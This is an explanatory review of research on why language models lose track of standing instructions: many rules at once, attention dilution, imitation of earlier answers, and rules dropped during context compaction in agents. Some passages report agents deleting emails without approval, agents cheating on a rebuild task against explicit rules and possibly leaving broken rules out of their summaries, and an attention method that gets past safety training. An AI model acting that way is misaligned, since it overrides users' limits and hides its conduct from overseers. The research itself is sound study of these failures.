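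In that smaller check, the models recited the rule in three of the 13 cases where they broke it. Gemini recited its rule in none of ten attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of ten. The models may have been unwilling to state the rule more than unable to remember it, since in at least one case Claude followed the rule and then refused to state it.

The six-model test gives cleaner evidence, because a program checked only whether the model followed the rule. At turn 50, models broke the rule in seven of 72 cases, and they could recite it in all seven. Five of the seven involved counting something within the answer. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a model can recite a rule and still break it, as Kruthof also found with research proposals. Asking an assistant to state its rules is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow them.

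Resending the rule after a failure fully restored compliance in 49 of Zhu and Yuan's 79 cases (62%), but a model that miscounts its own sentences will probably still miscount them after reading the limit again.

### The 200-turn test

An experiment in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) seems to contradict *SEQUOR* completely. At the start of a conversation, Ma and Liu gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model 12 facts or rules, including a project's codename, the user's favourite colour and an instruction never to reveal a secret key. Every later message contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of it contradicting the facts, and asked for a summary or for something that depended on the facts.

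GPT-4o kept all 12 items until the researchers stopped its conversation at turn 142, and DeepSeek kept all 12 through turn 200. When the user tried to rename the project, GPT-4o pointed out the original codename and asked for clarification.

The task and the grading probably explain the difference. The models can't, because GPT-4o is older than most of those in *SEQUOR*. Ma and Liu mostly measured whether the summary still contained the facts, so the model passed by stating them, much as in Zhu and Yuan's recitation test. *SEQUOR* measures whether the model follows a rule while answering a question about something else, such as giving a recipe without using pronouns.

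GPT-4o also often restated the facts word for word in its answers. Each summary left a new copy in the context for the next one, so the test wasn't really measuring items stated once. The copies would have preserved the facts even if the opening message had dropped out of the context. That may have happened in the longer run, since 200 messages averaging 600 words total 120,000 words, well above the roughly 100,000 tokens Ma and Liu allowed for.

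Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the type of rule matters. When Ma and Liu asked for a 1,000-word essay in a single message, GPT-4o wrote 326 words and DeepSeek wrote 130, though both models had kept a codename through more than 140 turns of noise. A customer-service assistant might likewise remember the customer's name all afternoon while its answers grow well past two sentences.

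### Longer text without more turns

To test whether the amount of text matters by itself, Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens in a single message. The text came from a generated book of facts about 8,780 fictional places, guilds and creatures. Models answered questions about the book almost perfectly up to a point between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, after which accuracy fell sharply. Near their limits, they mostly refused to answer instead of inventing facts. They also invented nothing in response to 5,760 questions about things the book never mentioned.

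These questions test whether a model can find a fact, which is easier than obeying a rule throughout an answer. Still, they suggest that a model can easily find a rule in a 50-turn customer-service conversation of 5,000 tokens. Some models did badly on VerIFY's 50-turn scripts, which were about that long, so compliance can fall long before a conversation is long enough to make facts hard to find.

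The length of the answer may matter more than the number of rules. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports a test in which models replace words in a text according to a set of rules, and sometimes lose the text altogether. The odds of this grew roughly with the text's length to the power of 3.5, so a model that lost 1% of texts of one length would lose about 10% of texts twice as long. The number of rules made no difference once length and the share of words to replace were fixed.

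Very long documents show a similar problem. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports tests with outputs of up to 500 sections, some of which had to meet particular requirements. Most models could handle 5 to 50 sections. In the 500-section task, 100 sections had special requirements, and no model delivered more than 40 of them correctly. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections in a 500-section document than in a 200-section one. These are older models, and newer ones may last longer, but if a request for a book-length report states a formatting rule only at the top, the later chapters are worth checking.

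### Many rules at once

The clearest evidence on the number of rules comes from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026), which tested 15 models on single prompts with 1 to 12 rules. One prompt had four rules for an essay on renewable energy: never use the letter "e", write exactly three paragraphs, use only words of up to eight characters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Software rejected combinations of rules that no answer could satisfy and did all the grading, a total of 369,753 checks.

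With *k* rules in the prompt, the average share of rules that models followed was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1).

Each extra rule therefore lowered the chance of following any given rule by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with up to eight rules, and it predicted the results for 9 to 12 rules to within 0.2 points on average. With eight rules, models followed about 41% of them, but only 5.7% of answers obeyed all eight.

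GPT-5.5 did best, following 98.4% of rules when given only one, 80.2% when given eight and 53.0% when given twelve. With seven rules, fewer than half its answers followed every rule, while 12 of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Failures on different rules cluster a little, though Vasileva describes them as nearly independent. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count. With six rules, GPT-5.5 followed 85.8% of them. If failures were independent, 40% of its answers would have been perfect, but at least half were.

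Some types of rule suffered much more than others:

| Rule | Compliance when alone | Average over prompts with 1 to 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Include a bullet list | 99% | 67% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |

Compliance with rules about structure and order fell about twice as fast as compliance with rules about particular words. The worst affected rules were generally those that require a running count or a check on every word, and models often came close, for example by writing 48 words instead of 50. For the customer-service company, this suggests that as it adds rules, the model will start breaking the two-sentence limit before it starts breaking a ban on the exact words "contact support". The result is only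 weak evidence about the broader ban on sending customers to support.

Vasileva concludes that reliability breaks down beyond five or six rules, but the exact number depends on the setup. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed some tasks that were possible, and about half of those failures were refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its output limit went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, so the lower limit had probably cut off many of its failed answers. One of the 36 types of rule requires palindromic sentences, which few developers need.

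A second benchmark, from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026), added up to 20 rules to requests for advice. Compliance per rule fell from about 96% with one rule to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. Compliance again held up best for rules about words and worst for rules about format and length.

The totals are hard to interpret, however, because Anand and Chattaraj didn't remove combinations of rules that can't all be followed. Their 22 rules include one for at most 50 words and another for at least 150, and a random set of 20 contains both about 82% of the time. The rule to answer in JSON conflicts with nine others. GPT-5-mini may have scored badly partly because it followed the JSON rule, which made those others impossible to follow. Real system prompts do contain contradictions, but the way to fix them is to edit the prompt.

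### Thousands of keywords

Models now handle long lists of required words more easily than a dozen mixed rules. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) tested 20 models on writing a business report that had to include up to 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, and GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000.

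The same model, GPT-5.5, followed only 53% of Vasileva's rules when there were twelve. A model can satisfy a keyword rule by writing the word once, anywhere, but it has to respect a limit on sentences until the end of the answer. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, takes its result as evidence that prompts can now hold thousands of instructions. That's true of keyword rules, but a 99% rate on 5,000 words still leaves about 50 missing, and few system prompts are just lists of words to include.

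Eliav's other experiment used a broader mix of rules, including word counts, required and forbidden words, exact openings and numbers of paragraphs. None of the five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote a perfect answer once there were 80 rules. If each model had followed every rule independently 99% of the time, about 45% of answers would have been perfect, so the actual rates must have been noticeably lower. With 160 rules, putting them in the system prompt instead of the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one.

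Adding rules lowers compliance even when there are only a few. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that compliance declined steadily across ten models as the number of rules rose to ten. In ComplexIF, most models' success rate with three rules was only about a third of their rate with one. Letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering raised its overall success rate from 22.3% to 37.6%.

Other remedies have helped less. Vasileva found that telling models to plan first didn't raise the number of rules they could handle. A second pass to correct the answer, or having a program choose the best of five attempts, raised that number by at most two. A rule's position in the list made almost no difference.

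Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the list of rules once. The new version grouped related rules, specified which took priority in a conflict, and ended with an instruction to verify them all. With 20 rules, the rewritten list raised GPT-5-mini's compliance from 20% to 32% but didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself. Padding the original list with extra text left GPT-5-mini at 21% and lowered Claude's compliance from 63% to 49%.

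## Why an early instruction loses influence

At turn 50, the two-sentence rule is still at the top of the model's input and the model can usually recite it, but the rule may affect the answer less than it did at turn 1. This may be because later text draws attention away from the rule, or because the model copies earlier answers in the conversation, including its own bad ones. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions about when repeating the rule should help.

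### How attention weighs earlier tokens

When a model computes its next token, attention determines how much each token already in the context contributes. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at the current position, the key describes what a token has to offer, and the value is the information itself. The score of token *j* measures how well its key matches the current query:

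*s*ⱼ = *q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and *d* is the length of the lists. The model turns the scores of all *t* tokens so far into weights:

*w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₜ))

The output is the weighted sum of the values, *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₜ*v*ₜ. The weights add up to 1, so any weight a new token receives reduces the total weight on the others.

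A model runs many of these operations, called heads, in each layer. Each head learns its own way of computing queries, keys and values, so heads can differ a lot. Robinette and colleagues plotted the weights of 16 heads in Gemma 7B for one conversation. In 12 of them, the tokens at the very end of the prompt dominated.

### Reading in one direction

Most language models process text causally, meaning that they can use earlier tokens when processing a token but not later ones, so the position of an instruction matters. Suppose a prompt contains a 10,000-token refund policy and the instruction "List the exceptions for damaged goods in at most two sentences."

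If the instruction comes after the policy, the model processes the policy's tokens without any information about the request, although it can still draw on the whole policy when it writes the answer. If the instruction comes first, the model can use it while processing each clause, but 10,000 tokens then separate the instruction from the answer. Putting a copy at each end avoids both problems.

Leviathan and colleagues say that doubling a whole prompt helps because every token in the second copy can draw on the complete first copy. This may not be the only reason, since three copies often did substantially better than two on their two list-searching tasks, even though the second copy already has the entire prompt before it.

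Causal reading matters more for the task in this example than for the length limit. The request for exceptions for damaged goods changes which clauses of the refund policy are important, while the two-sentence limit barely affects how to read it. So a second copy probably helps more with finding the exceptions than with keeping the answer short.

A system prompt comes before the conversation, so the model processes every customer message with the rules in its context. If a reminder at turn 40 helps, it must do something other than supply missing rules.

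### A dilution calculation

The simplest account of why a rule fades is dilution: as the conversation grows, the rule has to share attention with more tokens. Suppose an instruction is 20 tokens long and each of its tokens scores 4 points higher than an ordinary token. Each then has e⁴ times the weight of an ordinary token, or about 55 times. With 500 ordinary tokens in the context, the instruction's share of attention is

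20e⁴ / (20e⁴ + 500) = 69%.

| Copies of the instruction | Other tokens | Instruction's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 69% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 18% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 69% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 92% |

Ten copies of the instruction exactly offset a tenfold increase in other text. If the instruction were repeated for every 100 tokens of conversation, its share would stay at 92% however long the conversation became.

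This arithmetic shows how dilution could work, but it doesn't predict whether a model will comply. Training could teach a model to add 2.3 to the instruction's scores, which would have the same effect as ten copies of the instruction, because e^2.3 is about 10. Scores also change with the query. A head might give the length limit little weight in the middle of a refund amount and a lot at the end of the second sentence.

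*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits a model's prediction of the next token into contributions from each earlier token. Each contribution depends on both the attention weight and how strongly that token's value vector favours the prediction. A token with a large attention weight can therefore contribute almost nothing, and an instruction with 18% of the attention in one head may still have enough influence for the model to follow it.

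### Attention measured in conversations

The dilution account became popular partly because of an experiment on models that are now very old. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as one to reply in French and another to sound joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a program to score the answer. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. GPT-3.5 held up better but still lost about 10%.

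Li and colleagues measured how much attention Llama 2 7B gave to the system prompt. In the attention head they show, the prompt's share stayed roughly flat while the model wrote an answer and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, simple dilution would instead make the share fall with every new token, whether the user or the model wrote it.

One partial explanation is based on a simplified version of the network. The internal representations of tokens the model generates stay close to those of the system prompt, while a user's text adds new directions. On this view, 200 tokens from the user take more attention away from the system prompt than 200 tokens from the model.

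The experiment doesn't show that falling attention caused the falling compliance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only a correlation, and they measured attention in a much smaller model than the one whose compliance they tracked. They also found that the chatbot began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen. Diluted attention might explain why a model stops speaking French, but it doesn't explain why the model would start to sound joyful, which it must have picked up from its partner's messages.

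### Is the start of the context a bad place?

Earlier work found that models overlooked material in the middle of a long context, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". If distance from the answer were the main problem, information at the start should be the hardest to use.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) looked for such effects in 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers hid a sentence at one of 11 positions in texts of eight different lengths, then asked a question about it. Accuracy fell as the text grew, even though the question and the hidden sentence stayed the same. The sentence's position made no notable difference. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it benefits if long contexts look unreliable, but has no obvious reason to play down position. Vasileva likewise found that a rule's place in a list hardly affected compliance.

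In Chroma's tests, longer inputs made a hidden sentence harder for models to find, especially when it had less in common with the question. Standing instructions may lose influence in the same way. A customer's question about a late parcel has almost nothing in common with "Answer in at most two sentences", so nothing in it points the model back to the rule. Chroma tested only whether models could find a fact, though, so this is more a reason for suspicion than evidence about rules.

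Adding a single misleading sentence that resembled the right answer also lowered accuracy, and the drop was larger in longer inputs. For example, when the question asked about a classmate's writing advice, the misleading sentence gave a professor's. The amount of text around an instruction may matter less than whether some of that text competes with it.

### Increasing attention to the instruction

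A better test of the attention account is to raise the instruction's attention weight directly and see whether compliance improves. Li and colleagues did this with a method called split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to match. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 18% becomes 42%. The method made Llama 2 70B follow its system prompt better, but stronger settings also lowered its score on a general knowledge test.

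*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compares three newer methods on Llama 3 8B. PASTA reduces the attention weight of everything except the instruction in 700 selected heads. SpotLight guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention in every head. InstABoost, the paper's own method, adds the same constant to the instruction's attention scores everywhere, which multiplies its weight by up to 20. In the dilution calculation, this would be like writing the instruction up to 20 times.

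| Type of task | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt an AI persona | 86% | 89% | 79% | 93% |
| Express an emotion | 69% | 82% | 93% | 88% |
| Get past safety training | 0% | 0% | 3% | 59% |
| Answer questions correctly | 63% | 56% | 58% | 63% |
| Avoid toxic text | 64% | 58% | 58% | 62% |

Extra attention to the instruction clearly helped with personas and emotions, so how much attention a model gives an instruction can affect whether it follows it. The extra attention did nothing for question answering or toxicity, where the failures presumably had other causes. The prompts were also short, with the instruction just before the question, so the results don't show that declining attention causes failures after 50 turns.

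Too much attention to an instruction can make a model neglect the user's question. In one test, the model had to sound sad while answering "How do you define art?" When SpotLight set the instruction's minimum share of attention to 40%, the model wrote about its profound sadness and never discussed art.

Length can also weaken control that doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports tests of methods that change Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations to produce the effect of a formatting instruction. These methods worked up to about 2,000 tokens, but with one of them, compliance fell by more than half at 16,000 tokens. Because the activation change took the place of the instruction, dilution of the instruction's tokens probably didn't cause the drop.

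### Instruction guided attention

The most direct test in long conversations is instruction guided attention, which Robinette and colleagues tried on VerIFY. The method computes attention twice, once over the instruction's tokens and once over everything else, and mixes the two outputs:

*a* = α × *a*(instruction) + (1 − α) × *a*(rest)

With α = 0.6, the instruction gets 60% of the weight whether the rest of the conversation is 500 tokens long or 5,000, so a longer conversation cannot dilute it. Robinette and colleagues used this fixed weight in their recovery test, where an answer that breaks the rule appears five turns before the final question.

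| Model | Attention | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 27B | Normal | 73.9% | 33.6% | 31.8% | 46.4% |
| | Instruction guided | 83.6% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 7B | Normal | 55.0% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| | Instruction guided | 41.1% | 42.9% | 38.9% | 41.0% |

For Gemma2 27B, the decline with length almost disappeared, as the dilution account predicts. But length alone can't have caused the original collapse. At 50 turns, the same model followed 59% of style rules when every earlier answer in the script obeyed them, but under 2% in the recovery test. The two kinds of conversation were about equally long, so the difference probably came from the bad answer and the turns that followed it. Giving the instruction enough weight seems to have overcome those bad examples.

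Gemma 7B's compliance with style rules at 50 turns fell from 47% to 8%. Robinette and colleagues attribute the drop to evasive replies, which seldom follow the rule. The result is surprising because they had chosen the setting of α = 0.6 using this model. They tried five values of α and found that 0.8 and 1.0 gave higher compliance scores but mostly gibberish. At 0.8, one answer began with "Indeed", as the rule required, and then repeated the word "exorbit" until it broke down into slashes, but a program that checks only the first word would still pass it.

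The formula shows why high settings fail. At α = 1, the attention output contains nothing from the customer's question or the words the model has just written, so the model has little to base a sentence on.

Robinette and colleagues also tried adding 100 to the instruction's attention scores and report that this barely changed the attention weights. Under the attention formula, the instruction should have received nearly all the weight, so the change may not have worked as described. They give no results for instruction guided attention on the two Llama models, so the reported results are one success and one failure.

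### Copying the pattern in the context

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text as it began, so a run of five-sentence answers tends to lead to another one. This tendency lets a developer teach a model a format by showing a few examples, but the model's own mistakes can act as examples too. OpenAI warns that models given sample phrases may reuse them word for word until they sound repetitive, which is a mild version of the same problem.

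*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests what models do when an instruction conflicts with such a pattern. The first user message gave a rule for every question in the conversation, such as always answering "USA". The researchers then scripted between 1 and 50 assistant answers that all did something else, such as answering "EU", and let the model answer the next question itself. They tested 13 models with 35 sets of questions at each of 12 conversation lengths.

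Some rules asked for one fixed phrase every time. Others called for varied answers, such as translating each question into Russian when the scripted answers were in French. These are the shares of answers that followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths:

| Model | Fixed phrase | Varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
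| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 38% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

(For GPT-5.2 with fixed phrases, the paper gives 10% in one place and 17% in another.)

Dilution could explain some of the decline, because the scripted conversations became longer as the pattern grew, but it can't explain how early the failures began. With fixed phrases, four models were at or below 50% after a single contrary answer, when only a few words separated the instruction from the test question. Qwen3 235B averaged 1% over the 12 lengths, so it can't have exceeded about 12% even at the shortest.

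General ability did not predict well which models resisted. For fixed phrases, resistance had no significant correlation with scores on a hard science test or on IFBench, and for varied answers it correlated only weakly with IFBench scores. Nobody seems to know why the Llama models did so well.

Varied wording in the answers seems to protect an early instruction, while having to think about each question adds little. Camassa and Shiller ran two extra tests to find out why translation held up better than repeating "USA". In one, the model had to read each question and label it "science" or "humanities", which takes some thought but produces one-word answers. In the other, it ignored the question and wrote one to three sentences about a random animal or place. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 17% of the time in the labelling test and 79% to 94% in the random-facts test. This is good news for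 the customer-service developer, since support answers vary a lot.

Models also kept following an instruction for longer when they had been trained to agree with it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed an instruction to say something helpful or true, such as "The earth is round", in 87% of cases, and an instruction to say the opposite in 6%. A two-sentence limit neither matches the model's values nor conflicts with them.

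Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's score on varied answers from 57% to 92%, and Hermes-4 70B's from 4% to 60%. The written reasoning shows two different kinds of failure. In one case, Hermes-4 had to translate into Russian after 43 answers in French, and it inferred that the user must have meant French. This inference has some basis, because a user who has accepted 43 French answers without complaint may well be happy with them. In a customer-service chat, however, the person who wrote the rule isn't there to complain. In another case, Hermes-4 wrote in its reasoning that the earlier answers were wrong and that it would answer "USA" from then on, but it still answered "EU".

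In a smaller test, telling models that the earlier answers were scripted helped five of the six. Gemma 3 12B rose from 14% to 54%, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%, so the average gain of 8 points could easily be due to chance.

Imitation also works through attention. Some attention heads find earlier places in the text that resemble the current one and copy what came next, and Camassa and Shiller suggest that these heads dominate when every answer is the same short phrase. In the dilution account, attention to any other text weakens the instruction, but if imitation is the cause, the damage comes mostly from attention to text that sets a bad example.

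Some proposed fixes both shorten the context and leave fewer old answers to copy, so they are poor evidence that either a long context or copying is the cause. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, keeps standing instructions word for word at the front of the context, compresses each of the model's replies into a few special tokens, and drops turns that seem irrelevant. On Mistral 7B, this improved the average score by about one point out of ten over strong alternatives. Hong and colleagues attribute the instruction's loss of influence to attention giving every token equal weight, but the attention formula doesn't weight tokens equally.

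### When two instructions conflict

Sometimes the competing text is another instruction. OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that GPT-4.1 tends to follow the later of two conflicting instructions, so a customer who asks for a full explanation could override the two-sentence limit. This tendency may well be weaker in later models trained to prioritize developers' messages.

When the instructions appear only once, OpenAI prefers to put them above a long document. This is compatible with GPT-4.1 favouring later instructions, because the document usually contains no rival instruction to override. An early copy also lets the model read the document with the request already in its context.

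*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* presents an example in which a model followed the user's instruction over the system prompt. The model's attention concentrated on the user's instruction, especially in the later layers. This fits the idea that instructions compete for attention, but one hand-picked example can't establish a general rule.

Guardieiro and colleagues tested this idea in a small model trained on logic problems. They added text designed to make the model ignore one of its rules, and found that repeating this text made the model more likely to fail. When they increased the model's attention to the rules, it took more copies to cause the same failure. Repetition can therefore also strengthen text that competes with an instruction, such as a customer's request for full explanations, repeated ten times.

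### What each explanation predicts about repetition

If dilution were the whole problem, putting the rule in every message would keep its share of attention steady, and compliance wouldn't fall as the conversation grew. VerIFY's results for Llama3 70B allow a check:

| Earlier answers | Rule appears | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All obey the rule | Once | 83% | 82% | 78% |
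| | Every turn | 92% | 92% | 85% |
| All break the rule | Once | 59% | 31% | 16% |
| | Every turn | 76% | 53% | 31% |

Compliance fell by 44 points with a bad history, even though the rule was in every message, including the last. It fell by 6 points with a good history of nearly the same length, so most of the 44-point drop came from the bad examples, as expected if the model imitates them.

A longer conversation still seems to reduce compliance somewhat by itself. Chance compliance rises as a good history gets longer, which hides part of the decline. After allowing for that, stating the rule once fixed 66% of failures at 10 turns and 45% at 50, while repeating it every turn fixed 83% and 64%. Repetition raised compliance at both lengths but didn't slow the decline.

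If models imitate their earlier answers, repairing those answers should work better than sending reminders. VerIFY's evidence on this is mixed. Replacing a whole bad conversation history helped more than repeating the instruction, but rewriting only the bad answers helped Gemma2 27B much less than a plain reminder did.

Camassa and Shiller did not test a plain reminder, but one of their experiments was similar. Just before the final question, they asked the model to predict whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern, which mentioned both again late in the conversation. With fixed phrases, GPT-5.2's compliance rose from 10% to 33%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41% to 14%, and the average across models barely changed. A reminder that also describes the wrong behaviour may therefore reduce compliance in some models.

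If models favour later instructions, then out of 50 copies, the one in the newest message should have nearly all the effect. Li and colleagues found some indirect support for this when they compared split-softmax, which strengthens the original system prompt, with inserting new copies before the user's messages. They used settings that reduced the model's general knowledge by about the same amount. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, and repetition worked better later on. The test covered only 20 pairs of system prompts on Llama 2 70B, and it didn't measure the effect of the newest copy separately from that of the older ones.

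Because a causal model reads each token using only the tokens before it, repeating an instruction should help when the first copy comes after the material it applies to. Leviathan and colleagues' results support this, though only for the accuracy of answers. By the same reasoning, repeating a rule in a system prompt should not help, because every later token already comes after the rule.

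## Reminders and lost instructions in long-running agents

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as an email client or a file reader, and reading what they return. In a chat, a person writes every other message, but an agent may receive one request and then make hundreds of tool calls before anyone writes to it again. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled histories of about 100,000 tokens each. The histories made from ordinary chatbot conversations contained 257 user messages on average, and those made from an agent's web research contained one.

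Almost everything in an agent's context comes from tools or from the model itself. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that single runs on some programming tests produce several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models can read at once. When the context is nearly full, usually at 90% to 95%, the software that runs the agent compacts it, and the agent continues from a summary it usually wrote itself.

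### One rule through a long task

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a large inbox and adds "ask before deleting anything". The agent lists the emails, opens them one by one and suggests some to delete. After a hundred emails, the rule is tens of thousands of tokens back. It is still in the context word for word, but the model may fail to follow it for the same reasons as in a chat.

Then the context fills up, and a model summarizes it. The summary might keep the rule in a paraphrase, such as "The agent has reviewed 140 emails, found 60 candidates and needs approval to delete them." Or it might omit the rule, as in "The agent has reviewed 140 emails. The next step is to delete 60 promotional ones." The second version describes the work well, but an agent that reads it will probably delete the 60 emails without asking. At the next compaction, a model writes a new summary from this one, so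 the rule stays lost unless someone states it again.

A rule's chances depend on where the user wrote it. Anthropic documents these cases for Claude Code:

| Where the rule is | What compaction does to it |
|---|---|
| A chat message | Only the summary can carry it over |
| The rule file in the project's main folder | Claude Code reads the file from disk again |
| A rule file for one subfolder or file type | It drops out, and reloads when Claude next opens a matching file |
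| A hook (a script that runs at a fixed point, such as before a tool call) | Nothing, because the rule isn't in the context |

If an agent deletes the files in a subfolder with a single command, without opening any of them, the rule protecting those files may not be in its context.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, put the same rules in different places and then compacted the context. Violations didn't increase when the rules were in the system prompt, which the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rules were in a user message, and by 33 when they came from a tool.

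### Ignored or removed?

If the 60 emails disappear, the user can't tell whether the model ignored the rule or the software removed the rule from the context. Wang and colleagues distinguished these two causes in a very similar experiment. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, to suggest deletions and told it "don't act until I tell you to". After the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions.

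| Stage | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After compaction, rule in the summary | 25 | 2 |
| After compaction, rule missing | 75 | 28 |
| After compaction, user states the rule again | 100 | 13 |

Compaction had removed the rule in 28 of the 30 sessions that went wrong. In the other two, the model still had the rule but did not follow it. The same was true of the 13 violations after a restatement, when the rule was in the newest message. In the session that the paper prints, the summary had described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and one sentence from the user may not be enough to correct that. The rates are rough because the 100 sessions, which combine 20 random seeds with five ways of saying "continue", probably use only about 20 different summaries.

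Chen tested seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and found the same split. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rule 30% of the time on average, from never for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Three other models judged whether the rule had survived in 81 of the compacted contexts. The agents never broke the rule in the 18 contexts where it survived, but broke it in about 40% of the 63 where it didn't.

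GLM-5.1 did well mostly because it writes good summaries. In a further test on five of the rules, it broke them 7% of the time after reading its own summary and 53% of the time after reading one by DeepSeek. A developer who uses a cheaper model to write the summaries should therefore test them, even if the agent follows rules very reliably. Chen also forced the summaries to be short, so more rules were lost than would be with a generous limit. The share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23% as the limit shrank from 300 words to 15.

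### How often rules survive

Salle and colleagues measured how many instructions survived summarization in a more realistic task, in which agents had hours to rebuild a command-line program from scratch. The first user message contained three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries still omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.8, and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.7.

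Across models, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.9 in the first summary to 1.9 in the tenth and 2.7 in the thirtieth. Repeated summarising probably explains much of the increase, since nothing restores a lost rule. But the GPT models lost the most rules, and if they also compacted most often, they would count for more than Claude in the later averages.

Losing the rules doesn't explain why agents cheated in this experiment, because those that cheated had started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating might instead lead to the loss of the rules, because an agent that is breaking a rule has little reason to include it in its summary.

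For ordinary users, the best evidence comes from 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Salle and colleagues used one model to list the 269 constraints users had stated before a compaction, and another to check which ones the next summary kept. The summaries kept 81% overall. They lost only 6% of requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent that forgets what it was building can look at its half-finished files, but it can't learn from them that it should ask before deleting.

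If "ask before deleting anything" has a 64% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 26% chance of surviving three.

Wang and colleagues' own headline figure is far lower, at 17%, but it averages over methods that few developers would choose for this job. One method keeps only the last five turns and another deletes individual words, and both lost nearly every rule placed at the start. Most of the remaining summarisers were small open models. GPT-5.4 mini kept between 7% and 98% of rules, depending on the kind of history. Together, the two studies show that no single survival rate applies to all agents.

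Rewording or repeating a rule helped somewhat. On histories full of tool calls, gpt-oss-120b followed 24% of plainly worded rules, 38% of those introduced as "an important constraint", and 36% of those introduced as applying for the rest of the session. With both phrases, it followed 37%. The benefit of stating a rule in several messages levelled off after about 30 copies.

Shorter histories helped much more. In some tests by Wang and colleagues, instructions survived about 90% of the time when 10,000 tokens were compacted, and survival fell steadily as the history grew to 100,000 tokens. Compacting early therefore makes each summary more likely to keep the instruction, but it also requires more summaries. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run when compaction was set at 160,000 tokens, compared with two or fewer times at 380,000. Many current Claude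 models can read a million tokens, so many tasks will finish before compaction starts.

Test scores may not reveal lost instructions. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting the context into a summary earlier or later made no measurable difference to how well the agents did their tasks. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), which proposes a rival method, points out that errors in a summary can't be detected from the summary alone, so someone has to compare it with the original instructions.

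### Two incidents

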